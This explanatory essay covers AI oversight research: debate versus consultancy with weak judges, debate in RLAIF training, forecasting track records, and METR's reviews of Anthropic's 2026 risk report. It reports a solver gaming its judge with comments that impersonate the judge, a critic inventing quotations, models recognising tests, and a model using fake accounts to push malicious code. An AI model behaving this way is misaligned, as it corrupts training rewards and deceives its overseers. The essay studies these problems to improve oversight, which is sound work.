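"The man on the film is Tom Harker" is either true or false, but it has no list of requirements for the judge to sample at random. Although she can film the twins as often as she likes, she can't send the arsonist past the camera again. If the program is wrong about the eleven seconds of film, no question she can ask it has a known chance of exposing the mistake. "Harker is guilty of arson" is even harder to check, because it also depends on what he intended and on what a jury counts as reasonable doubt.

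Zhang and colleagues accept that their method doesn't cover contested judgements or claims whose evidence is unavailable. They also warn that comparing an answer with a source doesn't show that the source is right. Similarly, a model could give the engineer assessing the bridge a machine-checked proof that a beam will hold, given the readings from its strain gauge, but the proof would be just as valid if somebody had moved the gauge to another beam.

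Some parts of a forensic case can be stated formally. A company could prove that its program correctly calculated the ratio for the petrol can from the recorded peaks, two assumed contributors and Harker's profile. That proof would not cover facts about the can and the laboratory, so the defence would still have to check in other ways whether two people really contributed and whether the technician put the right swab in the tube.

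## How weaker judges perform, and how far a track record can be trusted

Most work people want from AI models comes without a proof that Lean could check, so a judge has to read it and decide whether it is correct. Researchers can measure how well a weaker judge does this by testing it on problems whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer unopposed.

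In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a story and the judge could not, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, so some of the gain probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2023 study, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

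### A judge with a critic

Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge except the correct answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from a set called ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a weaker model from the same developer judged whether it was correct. The judge saw one of three things:

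- the problem and the proposed answer, with no argument;
- the answer and the proposer's defence of it (consultancy);
- the answer, the defence and the views of a critic, who could agree or disagree (debate).

The same model served as both proposer and critic, and neither role required it to defend a position it judged wrong.

Plain accuracy would flatter a lazy judge. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 70% of the time. The researchers therefore used a score called macro-F1. For each kind of answer, correct and incorrect, F1 combines the share of those answers the judge labels properly (recall) with the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are right (precision):

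F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The lazy judge scores 82% for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | How often the judge checked for itself, consultancy / debate |
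|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67% / 53% |

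The last column covers a sample of verdicts that turned out to be right. The changes in the bottom two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

Where debate helped, the judges' false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they approved) fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct answers about as often as before. For 300 wrong answers, a ten-point fall would mean 30 fewer approvals. An adviser with no opponent mostly made the judge more likely to approve answers, whether they were right or wrong.

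Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better at spotting wrong answers than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge tests what the critic says. Both conditions held in the top three pairings, where the judges' scores came within three points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge, or slightly worse. Those judges also checked less themselves once the critic had objected, and tended to summarise the objection like a witness's testimony.

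Replies from the two sides made no measurable difference. A judge who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement did as well as one who saw the whole debate, so a developer who just wants a verdict could skip the later rounds.

The researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings and found their two conditions by looking at those same five. They sensibly advise developers to check that the critic beats the judge before using debate, but developers need problems with known answers to do this. The experiment also didn't train any model to win, so the critics had no reason to mislead the judge. A critic whose reward depends on the verdict would be much harder for a judge to work with.

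### Training a model against its judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when a model learns from a judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's judgements serve as another model's rewards. If the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, its rewards go up while its work gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

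The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems on its own and stayed unchanged throughout. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share, so a 6–2 verdict gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers to measure progress but not to calculate these rewards.

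At its best, the solver trained without a critic got 72.6% of new problems right, and the one trained by debate got 74.7%. A third solver, rewarded according to the true answers, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points, or about 45% of the gap, between training with the ordinary judge and training with the true answers.

The two-point gain is modest. The more useful result is that accuracy held up after the peak with a critic, whereas without one it fell as training went on, even though the rewards kept rising. This matters because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop training.

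The solver without a critic learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver in the debate version didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps. The critic learned to point out real gaps but also to quibble about the wording of problems. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it earned its reward by defeating them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

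The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic responded by inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy nearly to the level reached in debates with the normal judge. Replies had made no difference with the normal judge, as in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, so they may matter mainly when the judge can't recognise a false objection unaided.

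Debate also needed a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long ones. The researchers stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, and they think a critic trained without some such restriction will hack the judge by default. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver improved, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. The drawback of a word limit is that some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

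### What questions with known answers leave out

All these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judge. But a developer who has the answers doesn't need debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones on subjective questions than in mathematics. They also used the known answers to design the debate, finding that a word limit kept the judge's verdicts accurate. Without known answers, somebody setting up debates about research plans would have to guess the right limit.

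Another concern is that a judge that can solve 67% of the problems is only slightly weaker than a debater that gets about 75% right, while a city engineer may have to supervise an AI that understands bridges far better than she does. The results for Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight, are more encouraging, although a wrong answer to a puzzle is often easy to expose by comparing it with the examples. None of the experiments tested obfuscated arguments, whose errors even an honest opponent can't find.

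Kenton and colleagues also did not test a model with a stable goal of its own. They told some solvers to give wrong answers, and training soon taught the solvers to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This is encouraging evidence that training can override a bad instruction, but it is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to behave well while a judge is scoring it and to do something else afterwards. The researchers describe their test as relatively mild.

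### Forecasts that come true or don't

A judge who can't assess an argument could ignore it and go by how often its source has been right. Forecasting is the best case for this, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. That figure implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the professionals might be six points better or worse than the bots. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

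Another comparison supports the same conclusion. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) relays a July announcement that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the ForecastBench test. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Such a record can be more useful than an explanation. Suppose a city wants to know whether the price of steel will rise by March, and a bot puts the chance at 80%. If 160 of its last 200 forecasts at 80% came true, the city can sensibly plan on that figure without following the bot's reasoning. The record is hard to fake because nobody knew the answers when the bot made its forecasts. But it is evidence about that bot, not about AI in general. The team of all 274 bots in the Metaculus comparison trailed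 the professionals by 12 points.

The engineer who asks whether her bridge will last thirty years is in a worse position. She could ask the model for a hundred forecasts of next month's strain readings and count how many were right, but a model can predict next month well and still be wrong about slow corrosion. If it predicts that the bridge will fail and she has it repaired, she may never learn whether the prediction was right. Acting on advice often makes it impossible to check, which is usually not a problem with a forecast of steel prices.

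### Testing a DNA program and testing an AI model

DNA validation is a more demanding comparison, because laboratories make their own test mixtures and don't have to wait for answers. Somebody testing an AI supervisor would need questions that the tester can answer but the supervisor can't. Nobody has an answer key for the hardest questions, such as whether a model has hidden aims. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether other people find it, much as a technician adds a known person's DNA to a test mixture. But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

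Laboratories can also describe what makes a test sample similar to a real one, such as the number of contributors and the amount of DNA, but it's much less clear what makes one AI task similar to another. A supervisor who has checked a thousand short programs may then have to approve a month of work by a team of agents. The model changes too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that a severe hidden flaw in the present ones is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A laboratory can rerun old samples through a new version of its DNA software, but a more capable model may be able to do harmful things that no earlier test covered.

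The biggest difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a DNA program runs the same calculation on a volunteer's sample as on a murderer's. Anthropic's report also lists this as a limitation.

The problem has already complicated a real evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to greater awareness of being tested. The better results are reassuring if training explains them, but nearly worthless as evidence if test awareness does.

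Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent safety tests without a failure. By the rule of three, that would normally put its failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. If it recognised 90% of the tests and would have behaved well in those whether or not it was safe, only the other 300 are informative, and the limit rises to about 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, a dangerous model would be as likely as a safe one to produce the same clean record, so more tests of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

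A developer can respond by making tests more realistic or by monitoring the model in ordinary use. Monitoring covers plenty of real cases, but they come without an answer key, so a weak judge again has to notice the failures.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had to make a case to outsiders under these conditions. Its August report assessed, among other things, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the personal website ai.rud.is, the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

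METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These two judgements are compatible because the reviewers had a different reason for thinking the risk low. They relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is also capable of causing one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence leaves a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a misaligned model of its ability would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe:

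0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

Somebody could call that risk low and still think that nobody had come close to ruling out misalignment. If a more capable successor had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe when misaligned, the same evidence about alignment would leave a risk of 1 in 50. An argument based on limited ability therefore stops working as models improve, and developers will next need evidence of alignment, which METR found inadequate.

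The main thing missing was evidence that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a problem. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that these methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so an assessment that found nothing wrong gave only weak reassurance.

The reviewers also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had read examples in the internal version of the report that the company left out of the public one. Even a careful reader of the public version could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

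Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they were assessing Anthropic's account of its tests. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

METR reached a similarly divided verdict in November on a different danger, that AI systems will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time the reviewers had much more access, including extensive private data, but the public did not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the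 same day, discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason, especially for people who want AI development to slow down. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who can't see the evidence has to trust METR's judgment in choosing among them, as well as its honesty.

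Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should see enough of the evidence to form their own views, though she accepts that they must trust evaluators not to lie. Publishing the evidence would also let them tell careful evaluators from friendly ones. Metaculus can rank forecasters by their results because its questions resolve within months. METR's estimates of catastrophic risk have no comparable record, and a year without a catastrophe would not provide one, because that is the most likely outcome whether the yearly risk is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50.
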